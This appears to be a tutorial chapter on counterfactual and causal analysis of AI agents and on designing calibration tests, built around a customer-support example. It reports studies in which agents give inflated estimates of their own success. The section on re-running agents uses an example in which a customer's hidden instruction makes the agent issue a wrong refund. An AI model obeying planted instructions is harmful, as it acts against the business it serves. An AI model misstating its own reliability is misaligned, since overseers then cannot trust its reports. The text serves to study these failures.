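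Huang and colleagues use the lower end of such ranges to train cautious agents. Suppose the expert in the corridor walks forward 60% of the time at some spot and always gets through when it does. An agent that always walks forward there could then, in the worst case consistent with the logs, get through only 60% of the time. This is its true success rate if the expert walked forward whenever the wind allowed it. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering angle, the logs almost never contain the exact action being evaluated, so Huang and colleagues have to assume that similar actions in similar situations have similar results.

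A *sensitivity analysis* measures how strong the hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose an analyst without difficulty records claims that the always-canned policy would solve at least half of all problems. Canned replies solved 64% of the tickets that received them, so the claim holds if they would also have solved at least 36% of the investigated tickets. The analyst must judge from other knowledge whether the two success rates could plausibly differ by more than 28 points. In this example, canned replies would have solved only 16% of the investigated tickets, because nine in ten of those were hard, so the claim is false.

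A small randomised trial needs no such judgement. If the company assigned 200 tickets by coin flip, about 100 to each action, and checked whether each problem was solved, it could expect a difference of 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13. The trial would leave about 35 more problems unsolved than investigating all 200 tickets would. The old logs can still be useful, even if they are confounded. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes methods that first draw what conclusions they can from such logs and then refine them through experiments.

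Developers can also build randomisation into the agent. If it takes each of its two actions at least 5% of the time in every situation and the software records the probabilities, no single decision logged from then on will need a weight above 20.

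## What would have happened in a single run

The estimates in the previous section are averages over many cases, but some questions concern a single case. A court hearing a malpractice claim has to decide whether the patient would have avoided injury if the doctor had met the standard of care. A developer may want to know whether a failed run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently at one step. The run contains evidence about the circumstances the agent faced, so the other action's average success rate is only part of the answer.

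### Three steps

Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from what happened. The result is usually a probability distribution, because different values could have led to the same events.
2. *Action*: replace the function for the action with the alternative, as in any intervention.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything downstream, using the inferred background factors.

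A forecast of an intervention skips the first step and draws the background factors afresh.

Suppose a hard ticket got the canned reply, the problem stayed unsolved, and the customer gave up, so the ticket stayed closed. The support-desk model has two background factors, the stubbornness score and the random number behind "closed". Abduction puts the score between 0.1 and 1 and the number between 0 and 0.9. If the agent had investigated instead, it would have solved the problem with a probability of 56%, as calculated earlier. In the other 44% of cases, the ticket would have stayed closed only if the number was below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%. The overall probability that the ticket would have stayed closed is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.22, or about 65%, compared with 68% for a new hard ticket.

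If the customer had reopened the ticket after the canned reply, the number would have to be above 0.9. They would then also have reopened it after a failed investigation, so the answer would drop to 56%.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to learned simulators. A simulator may produce a plausible future for each of two actions and still fail as a counterfactual model, because the hidden circumstances differ between the two futures.

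### Why perfect experiments can leave the answer open

The 56% figure depends on the assumption that one stubbornness score determines the outcome of both actions. Success rates of 60% for investigations and 10% for canned replies don't show whether the two actions solve the same tickets. The table shows two extreme possibilities for 100 hard tickets.

| | Greatest possible overlap | No overlap |
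|---|---|---|
| Both actions would solve the problem | 10 | 0 |
| Only an investigation would | 50 | 60 |
| Only the canned reply would | 0 | 10 |
| Neither would | 40 | 30 |
| Share of canned-reply failures that an investigation would have solved | 50 of 90 (56%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |

Both columns are consistent with every possible experiment on success rates. The counterfactual probability is therefore *non-identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would only narrow it to between 56% and 67%. Both columns also give investigation the same average success rate, 60%. In the first, an investigation would have solved 56% of the cases where the canned reply failed and all of the cases where it succeeded. In the second, an investigation would have solved 67% of the cases where the canned reply failed and none of the cases where it succeeded.

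The answer is 56% if we assume *monotonicity*, which here means that investigating a ticket never does worse than sending the canned reply. This is plausible but not certain, because the canned reply might contain the one instruction that an investigating agent overlooks. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the tightest possible bounds for such questions and show that the estimate made under monotonicity is still a valid lower bound when monotonicity fails.

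They distinguish three quantities. The *probability of sufficiency*, calculated above, is the chance that an action would have brought success in a case where the agent didn't take it and failed. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the agent would have failed without the action in a case where it took the action and succeeded. For a hard ticket that the agent investigated and solved, this is between 83% and 100%. The third is the chance that a case would succeed with the action and fail without it, which is between 50% and 60% for hard tickets.

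More information about a case can narrow the range. Suppose half the hard tickets concern billing. Investigations solve 100% of the billing tickets, and canned replies solve 20%. For the other half, the rates are 20% and 0%. The averages are still 60% and 10%, but the answer is now 100% for a billing ticket and 20% for any other hard ticket. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general method for tightening the bounds with partial causal knowledge.

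Physical systems sometimes justify the stronger assumption that a hidden disturbance, such as a current pushing a boat, acts as a force separate from the agent's command. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate what would have happened under a different action. It takes the observed outcome and adds the difference between a world model's predictions for the alternative and actual actions. If the model predicts 10 metres of travel for the actual command and 14 for the alternative, and the boat travelled 7, the estimate is 11. On four simulators, this method raised the explained share of variation in counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the command, or when a small change has an abrupt effect, as in a collision.

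In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals for training. They compare an agent's reward with the reward it would have received had it acted differently under the same environmental randomness, which helps separate the effect of the action from luck.

### More than two outcomes

Monotonicity has no obvious meaning when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates the problem with an action that can lead to four categories of outcome and an analyst who knows all the probabilities exactly.

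| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken, *p* | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative, *p′* | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ratio *p′*/*p* | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

One mechanism with these probabilities divides the line from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one for each category, and draws a random number to pick the category. The order of the intervals affects the counterfactual but not the probabilities.

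Suppose the action led to category 2. The number was then between 0.25 and 0.5, whether the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3. Under the alternative, this stretch belongs to category 3 in the first order and category 4 in the second. So the two mechanisms predict the same results for every experiment but give different answers, each with certainty, about what the alternative would have led to in this run.

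Category 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of category 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome *i* occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome *j* only if

*p′*_j / *p*_j > *p′*_i / *p*_i

In the example, this leaves categories 2 and 4. With two possible actions and two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so stability gives 56% for the hard ticket.

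Stability alone doesn't determine how likely category 4 is. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies it and makes category 4 certain, but another stable mechanism makes category 2 certain. Oberst and Sontag therefore choose one particular mechanism, the *Gumbel-max* model:

outcome = the *j* with the largest value of log *p*_j + *g*_j, where *g*_j = −log(−log *u*_j)

Each *u*_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A category's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random term computed from *u*_j, and the model selects the category with the highest score. The random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, so the model selects each category with exactly its own probability. The counterfactual keeps the random terms and replaces *p* with *p′*. The outcome can then change only to a category whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original category's, so the model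 satisfies stability.

The simplest way to carry out abduction is to draw many sets of bonuses and discard those that would not have produced the observed outcome. A faster procedure wastes no draws:

1. Draw the winning score from a standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw every other category's score from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning score.
3. Subtract log *p*_j from each score to recover the bonuses.
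4. Add the bonuses to log *p′*_j and pick the highest total.

Repeating this gives category 2 about 77% of the time and category 4 about 23%. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could show whether this mechanism is the true one.

### Finding a flaw in a sepsis policy

They use the model to look for errors in a policy before anyone applies it. Their test case is a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. 20% of patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose fluctuate more. At each step, a policy can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if three or more of the four measurements are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped.

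Oberst and Sontag treated 1,000 simulated patients for up to 20 steps each, using a behaviour policy that was based on full knowledge of the simulator and took a random alternative action 5% of the time. They then hid glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated a model from what remained, and calculated the best policy for that model. They expected this policy to do worse than the behaviour policy, and it did when they ran it on 1,000 new patients.

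The usual estimates, from self-normalised importance weighting and simulation in the estimated model, instead favoured the new policy. The average over counterfactual runs was similarly optimistic because it depends on the same faulty model.

For each patient, Oberst and Sontag sampled five counterfactual runs under the new policy and compared the most common result with what had happened. In 10% of cases, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them.

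For one of these patients, the counterfactual runs match the record until the two policies first choose different actions. The new policy then stops treatment, and the patient soon goes home in all five runs. But the full record shows that glucose was dangerously low at several points where the new policy would have withheld treatment. The model couldn't take glucose into account, and it had learned from the records that patients usually go home if their other three measurements are normal and treatment stops.

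A doctor who read the full chart could have noticed the same problem, but the experiment involved no doctors, and Oberst and Sontag knew which variables they had hidden. Their method narrows down which charts to read, but finding the error still requires information that isn't in the model. A different mechanism might also have selected different patients, and Oberst and Sontag leave it to later work to determine how much the choice of mechanism matters.

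### Bounds over many mechanisms

An analyst can avoid choosing a mechanism by calculating the lowest and highest answers that any acceptable mechanism gives. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for agents whose next state depends only on the current state and action. It treats each value of the background factor as a table that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. A mechanism is a probability distribution over these tables. Even with four states and two actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 tables, so the paper gives formulas that calculate the bounds without a search.

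Their method also allows for uncertainty about the transition probabilities, which an analyst usually estimates from limited data. The support desk's logs contain only 50 hard tickets with canned replies. Suppose the data are compatible with success rates of 5% to 20% for canned replies and 55% to 65% for investigations. Even if monotonicity holds, the chance that an investigation would have solved the failed ticket could be anywhere from 44% to 63%. Here, the small sample causes more uncertainty than the unknown mechanism.

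Lally and colleagues still assume counterfactual stability, and they add a broader form of monotonicity. It says that observing an outcome can't lower that outcome's probability under the alternative, or raise the probability of any other outcome that could have occurred. Without these assumptions, the bounds are often as wide as 0% to 100%, and the uncertainty compounds over a run. With them, the probability of category 4 in Oberst and Sontag's example is between 0% and 50%.

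Lally and colleagues use the bounds to search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have achieved a required result under every acceptable mechanism, including the worst case. Such a set may not exist.

### Replaying a language model's random choices

An agent built on a language model adds its own randomness, because the model calculates a probability for every next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues, and separately Ravfogel and colleagues, represent this choice with the Gumbel-max mechanism, which adds a random bonus to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what a model would have written with a different prompt, they infer the bonuses behind the original reply, change the prompt, and generate a new reply with the same bonuses. They can also change the model instead of the prompt.

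Reusing the stored bonuses prevents chance differences from being mistaken for the effect of a change. Suppose a support agent sends canned replies to half its customers at random, and a developer wants to know whether one customer's name affected the reply. If changing the name leaves all the probabilities the same, the agent gives the same reply in the replay. Without the stored bonuses, the agent would act differently on a second run half the time, even though the name has no influence. Using the same bonuses for two models can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare them.

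Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that this method preserves tokens when it should preserve meaning. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Because the token "2" must have had a large bonus in the first scene, the replay makes it more likely in the second, so an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to face the lion. If the second scene offers more options than the first, the original choice also provides no evidence about the extra options' bonuses.

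Pona and colleagues instead describe each action by a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, such as "cautious" or "brave". They apply abduction to the feature, predict its value in the new situation, and sample an action that fits. An expert can define the features, or another language model can propose them. The method requires only samples from the agent's model, though possibly many of them.

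Pona and colleagues measured how often a feature's most probable value differed between the original text and the counterfactual. In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL's internal representations to make biographies of men resemble those of women, and the feature was the person's profession. In the other, they changed a word in the prompt, and the feature was the emotion expressed in the continuation.

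| Feature value changed | With features | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

These results show that the method works as designed, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. The method deliberately favours the original feature value, so a low rate of change is expected, and nobody knows what the model "would have" written. Favouring the same profession could also hide a real effect. If the model associates certain jobs with men, a developer may want to see the profession change.

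### The case against stored noise

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a model's counterfactual reply to another prompt is whatever it produces when run on that prompt. A developer can run the model many times to get the distribution of counterfactual replies. This works with any commercial model, because it doesn't require access to the sampling process.

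A computer imitates random choices with a deterministic program, which may start from a number such as the current time. If the causal model included that number, the reply to a different prompt could depend on whether the prompt was sent on Tuesday or Wednesday. Beckers considers such details irrelevant and begins the argument by treating each token as a truly random draw, with no hidden noise behind it.

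On this view, the original reply provides no evidence about what the model would have written after a different prompt. Each token a language model generates depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for every token that follows. Beckers proves that the counterfactual distribution is then the same as the model's ordinary distribution for the new prompt.

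Beckers also objects to the Gumbel-max model in particular. In one example, a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the observed value is 1. Under the alternative, the probabilities are 40%, 0% and 60%. Both remaining values are consistent with stability, which doesn't require any change to their probabilities. The Gumbel-max model still changes them to 35% and 65%, and Beckers thinks nothing in the observation justifies the shift.

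Stability does not require stored noise. Beckers suggests excluding the outcomes that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Whether stability is desirable depends on the purpose. It is unhelpful, for instance, in a search for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different reply.

The difference is clearest when a change has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 equally likely replies whatever the prompt. Under stability, the same reply would certainly have followed a different prompt, while for Beckers the chance is one in 1,000. Both sides agree that the prompt doesn't influence the distribution of replies, so a developer who only wants to test for that influence can compare the distributions under the two prompts without settling the dispute.

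Beckers's result does not extend to the rest of an agent's run. The environment may contain hidden facts that persist whatever the agent does. The next state may also depend only on the current one, so an altered run can return to conditions already observed in the original run. At the support desk, abduction about the ticket is therefore still necessary even if the model's own choices are truly random.

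### Re-running an agent from a chosen step

Developers often start with a failed run and want to know which step caused the failure. Asking a language model to find that step in the log is unreliable. On the Who&When benchmark, the best such method identified the right step about 14% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead re-runs the agent from each step in turn. It restores what the agent had seen at that point, changes something, and runs the agent from there many times.

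The basic change is to *resample* the step by letting the same agent choose again in the same situation. An evaluator can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to a different model. The measured effect is the difference between the original failure and the share of re-runs that fail.

Resampling a step also resamples every later step, which can make an innocent early step look guilty. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. Suppose the agent obeys such instructions 30% of the time. Re-running it from each step could then give these results:

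| Step resampled | Re-runs that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% |
| Decide whether to refund | 30% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Resampling the first step helps only because the agent then makes the refund decision again. Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule is therefore to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is the decision to refund.

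The rule's result depends partly on the number of re-runs. If resampling the third step prevented the refund 2% of the time, 20 re-runs would probably not reveal this, but a few thousand would, and the blame would move to the third step.

When two steps cause a failure jointly, their separate effects can add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling one step while the other stays wrong prevents 70% of failures, so the separate effects add up to 140%. Resampling both prevents 91%, because both go wrong again 9% of the time. The *Shapley value* divides this 91% between the steps by averaging each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held at their original actions. Whichever step is held first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and the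 second raises it from 30% to 100%. Each step comes first in one of the two orders, so its share is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455.

In a synthetic case with this structure, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and close to zero for an irrelevant third step. In another synthetic case, the point-of-commitment rule found the one step that mattered. These tests show that the calculations work when the true causes are known, but Shah doesn't measure accuracy on real agent failures.

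Resampling also can't find an error that the agent always makes. A support agent that sends every customer the same canned reply would send it again in every re-run, so no step would show an effect. To find this error, someone has to choose a different action and force the agent to take it.

### Replacing a step with a correction

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. It replaces the step with each correction in turn, then re-runs or predicts the steps that follow. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. Among the successful corrections, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

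This procedure repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%). The comparison methods, which have the model criticise and rewrite its answer, started from their own sets of failures.

| Tasks | Failures repaired by CausalFlow | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Difficult web searches (SealQA Hard) | 21.9% | 17.3% |
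| Medical web searches (MedBrowseComp) | 44.5% | 6.7% |

On the mathematics problems, part of the advantage comes from having more failures to repair. The method requires agents to record their work in a fixed format, which lowered their initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought accuracy back to 88.1%.

A more serious problem is that the model proposing corrections could see the right answer, although its instructions told it not to use the answer directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and six on MedBrowseComp, but made no difference on the other two sets. For both kinds of web search, a language model also predicted whether the repair would succeed, instead of the remaining steps being run. After checking a sample by hand, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

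Repairing a run by replacing a step doesn't show that the original step was wrong. The agent may have reasoned correctly from a false search result, and replacing a late step with the right answer would still repair the run. Causal Agent Replay tests whether the agent might have avoided the failure by choosing again, while CausalFlow tests whether a better step was available. For the support agent that always sends a canned reply, the first test would show no effect, but the second could show that a better reply would have repaired the run.

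### Why a re-run is not a strict counterfactual

Both methods estimate how an intervention changes what follows a given point in a run. A strict counterfactual would also keep the original run's background factors the same, including the random events after that point. Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in both versions, which is difficult once the two conversations diverge.

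Suppose a developer takes hard tickets from a simulated support desk that a canned reply failed to solve, returns each to the moment before the reply, and has the agent investigate instead. If the simulator draws a ticket's stubbornness score when the agent acts, each re-run gets a new score, and 60% of re-runs succeed. If the simulator draws the score when the ticket arrives and saves it, every re-run of the same ticket gives the same result, and investigating solves 56% of the failed tickets. Only the second simulator gives the strict counterfactual, and its answer is correct for real customers only if the simulator's mechanism is correct.

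Saving the hidden state doesn't by itself make an estimate counterfactual. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses saved states to compare actions at a given point in a language agent's run. The comparison averages over all the hidden states consistent with what the agent has seen, without selecting runs by how they ended. In the support desk example, it would give 60% even with saved scores, because it would include the tickets that the canned reply solved. This average is the more useful figure for a developer deciding how the agent should handle similar tickets.

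Outside a simulator, restoring the earlier state may be impossible. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that a text log doesn't capture hidden state, external services change, and some operations are irreversible. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason. A company can investigate a real ticket after the canned reply has failed, but by then the customer may have changed the settings that caused the problem.

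## How calibration tests are designed and run

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. But most of the probabilities that agents state are forecasts, such as an 80% chance that a reply will solve a customer's problem, and testers can compare these with what happens next. If *c* is the stated probability, and *Y* is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the agent is calibrated when

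P(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every probability *p* that it states.

### Choosing the event

If the support agent sends everyone the canned reply, a 94% forecast is calibrated as the chance that a ticket will be closed, but far too high as the chance that it will be solved. A tester who checks the forecasts against closures won't discover this by collecting more tickets, because the forecasts will keep matching the closures.

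Testers should define the event the agent predicts precisely enough that two people would label the same ticket the same way. For "solved", they need a deadline and a rule for tickets that a human colleague finished. The agent's prompt has to describe the same event. An agent asked how confident it is "in its reply" may give the probability that the text is accurate, which can be high even when the advice is too general to solve the ticket.

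### Collecting forecasts and outcomes

The agent has to state its probability before the result could influence it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared estimates made at different times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. It made the estimate before the work began, at three points during it, or after reading the finished code. The estimating agents had read-only access, so they couldn't run the tests and see the outcome.

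| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Reading the finished code did not make the estimates more informative. A common measure of how well estimates separate successes from failures is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made before the work scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and estimates made after it scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The earlier estimates did better for all three models, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference for any one of them. During the work, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell in 97% of runs, but by no more in failed runs than in successful ones.

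Testers should also decide on the sample, the measures and how to treat unusable answers before seeing any results. If they check 20 kinds of ticket separately at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect one false alarm even when the agent is perfectly calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their plan for a study of 11 models in advance and listed their later departures from it. In one departure, they dropped 54 answers such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable answer. That left 86 of the 230 logic questions from a law-school admission test, and the models may be better or worse calibrated on the rest.

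Whoever labels the outcomes should not see the agent's stated probabilities. Suppose an auditor looks less carefully at tickets where the agent was 95% confident, and records a fifth of the unsolved ones as solved. If the agent really solved 75% of these tickets, the recorded rate is 80%, and the agent looks overconfident by 15 points instead of 20.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the company tests a new support agent on 1,000 tickets and audits all of them. For each ticket, the agent gives one of three probabilities that it will solve the problem.

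| Stated probability | Tickets | Solved | Gap, in points | Standard error if calibrated, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 400 | 280 (70%) | 10 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 20 | 1.3 |

A *reliability diagram* plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here, the point for 60% is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, so the agent is overconfident when it states high probabilities.

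The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its sign and weighting each group by its number of cases:

ECE = 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.10

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)²

Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The support agent scores 0.228. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts:

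- *Reliability* is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.016.
- *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 68.5%. Here it is 0.0035.
- *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the event occurs. Here it is 0.685 × 0.315 = 0.2158.

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The low resolution shows that the agent's probabilities are of little use for predicting which tickets it will solve.

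An agent that gave every ticket a 68.5% chance would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.216, which is better than the real agent's. But its forecasts would be useless for deciding which tickets to pass to a person. A calibration test therefore also needs a measure of how well the forecasts tell cases apart, such as resolution or the AUROC. The real agent's AUROC is 0.57.

Testers can *recalibrate* the agent by replacing its 80% with 70% and its 95% with 75%. This removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.212, but the AUROC remains 0.57, because the tickets are still in the same order. (The corrected values need checking on new tickets, since they were fitted to these.)

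The same distinction helps explain a result from Kaddour and colleagues, who found that asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But the estimates fell by almost the same amount for successes as for failures, so the prompt mostly made the agent more pessimistic overall. A standard recalibration of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. For the other two models, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failures than for successes, though 100 tasks were again too few to establish that the difference was real.

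### How many cases a test needs

If an agent's stated probability *p* is correct, the observed frequency in *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the agent gives each of 400 tickets an 80% chance of being solved, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency is five standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. With 20 tickets, the standard error is 9 points. A calibrated agent would solve 14 or fewer of them about a fifth of the time, so a 10-point gap would not show that the agent is miscalibrated.

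If outcomes given a stated probability of 80% occur only 70% of the time, a tester needs about 140 tickets to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point shortfall requires about 530. These numbers apply to a single stated probability. Detecting such gaps separately at ten different probabilities requires roughly ten times as many tickets.

Small samples also inflate the calibration error. Chance gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy don't cancel out, because the formula uses their absolute values. A perfectly calibrated agent that stated 60%, 80% and 95% in the same proportions as above would have an average calibration error of about 0.016 on 1,000 tickets and 0.07 on 50. A reported error of 0.07 is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size.

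### Bins

The support agent states only three probabilities. If an agent states many, testers usually group nearby values into bins of equal width or with equal numbers of cases. Binning can hide errors. Suppose an agent states 81% for 100 tickets and solves 71, then states 89% for another 100 and solves 99. A bin from 80% to 90% has an average forecast of 85% and a solution rate of 85%, so its measured gap is zero although both forecasts were 10 points off.

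Narrower bins prevent such cancellation but contain fewer cases, so the gaps due to chance are larger. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the least biased number of bins changed with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases were generally less biased than bins of equal width. Testers should report results for several reasonable choices of bins.

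No method can measure calibration error accurately in every case. Suppose all of an agent's forecasts are close to 50%, but no two are identical. Every forecast might be right, or each exact value might always go with the same outcome, so that 50.013% always means success and 50.014% always means failure, with no pattern across values. A sample that contains each value once looks the same either way. But the average squared gap between the forecast and the true success rate is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if the forecasts can take any value in some interval around *c*, every estimator of the average squared gap has a worst-case bias of at least *c*(1 − *c*)/2, however large the sample.

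*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) similarly concludes that testers can verify a low calibration error without further assumptions only if the forecasts take a limited set of values. Language models often meet this condition because they tend to state round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models on one set of questions were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

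For forecasts that vary continuously, Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that doesn't use bins. Testers sort the cases by stated probability, subtract the stated probability from each outcome, multiply the results for each pair of neighbours, and average the products. If the agent is calibrated, chance errors in neighbouring cases are unrelated and the average is close to zero. If its forecasts are all 10 points too high, the average is about 0.01, which is 0.1 squared.

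The expected value of this measure never exceeds the true average squared gap. It falls short by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases and *V* is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases and a *V* of 1, the shortfall is at most 0.002. The measure fails only when the gap changes sharply and repeatedly, as in the example with forecasts close to 50%.

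### Significance tests

A significance test shows whether chance alone could plausibly explain the measured error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a simple one:

1. Keep the stated probabilities, and draw a new outcome for each case as if its probability were right.
2. Calculate the calibration error for these artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the artificial error is larger than the real one. This share is the p-value.

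For the support agent, the artificial errors would average 0.016 and almost never reach the real error of 0.10. In its simplest form, the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test divides the gap between observed and expected counts in each group by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The support agent scores 0 + 25 + 253 = 278, whereas a calibrated agent would average 3.

How the resampling is done affects the test's result. In experiments that *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) cites, a variant called consistency resampling gave p-values that were too small, so the test rejected calibrated models too often.

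A statistically significant result may also be unimportant. If an agent states 80% confidence on every ticket and solves 79% of them, a test with 100,000 tickets will almost certainly reject calibration, but few decisions depend on one percentage point. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, no real dataset matches a theoretical distribution perfectly, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection. Testers should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and report the size of the gap alongside the p-value.

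### Steps from the same run

The formulas above assume independent cases, but an agent that forecasts its final success at every step of a run produces many forecasts that share one outcome. Suppose it completes 100 runs of ten steps each, always states 80%, and succeeds in 75 runs. With only 100 independent outcomes, the standard error is 4 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Treating the 1,000 forecasts as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 1.3 points and make the gap look like four standard errors.

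Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, calculate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole runs at random from the sample, with all their steps, and redoing the analysis each time. When several runs share a task, they draw whole tasks instead. If the analysis includes a fitted model, such as a recalibration, they refit it each time. In one of their experiments, refitting roughly doubled the width of the confidence intervals for fitted models.

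### Outcomes that are missing because of the forecast

Suppose the company lets the support agent handle a ticket only if the agent states at least an 80% chance of solving it, and gives the others to people. The testers then don't learn whether the agent would have solved the 300 tickets it gave a 60% chance, so they can't tell that those forecasts are accurate. They can measure the calibration error only on the other 700 tickets, where it is 0.14.

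The company could let the agent handle a random fifth of the low-confidence tickets and count each one five times. That would give 60 outcomes, enough to estimate the solution rate with a standard error of about 6 points. In long runs, the same problem arises when an agent stops as soon as its confidence falls, because the later steps then come only from runs with high forecasts. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off such stopping rules during the test or correcting for the selection.

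### Forecasts about an action's effect

Confounding can make a forecast about an action look calibrated when it isn't. An agent that states "64% if I send the canned reply" for every ticket would match the old support logs perfectly, but it would solve only 40% of tickets if it sent everyone that reply. Testing such a forecast requires outcomes from randomly assigned actions, or logged outcomes reweighted to imitate random assignment.

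Testers can also check an agent's forecast of how much an action changes an outcome. Suppose the agent predicts that investigating a hard ticket instead of sending a canned reply would raise the chance of solving it by 50 percentage points. Testers can observe only one of the two results for each ticket, so they randomly assign the two actions among tickets with this forecast and compare the solution rates. With 100 tickets for each action, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points.

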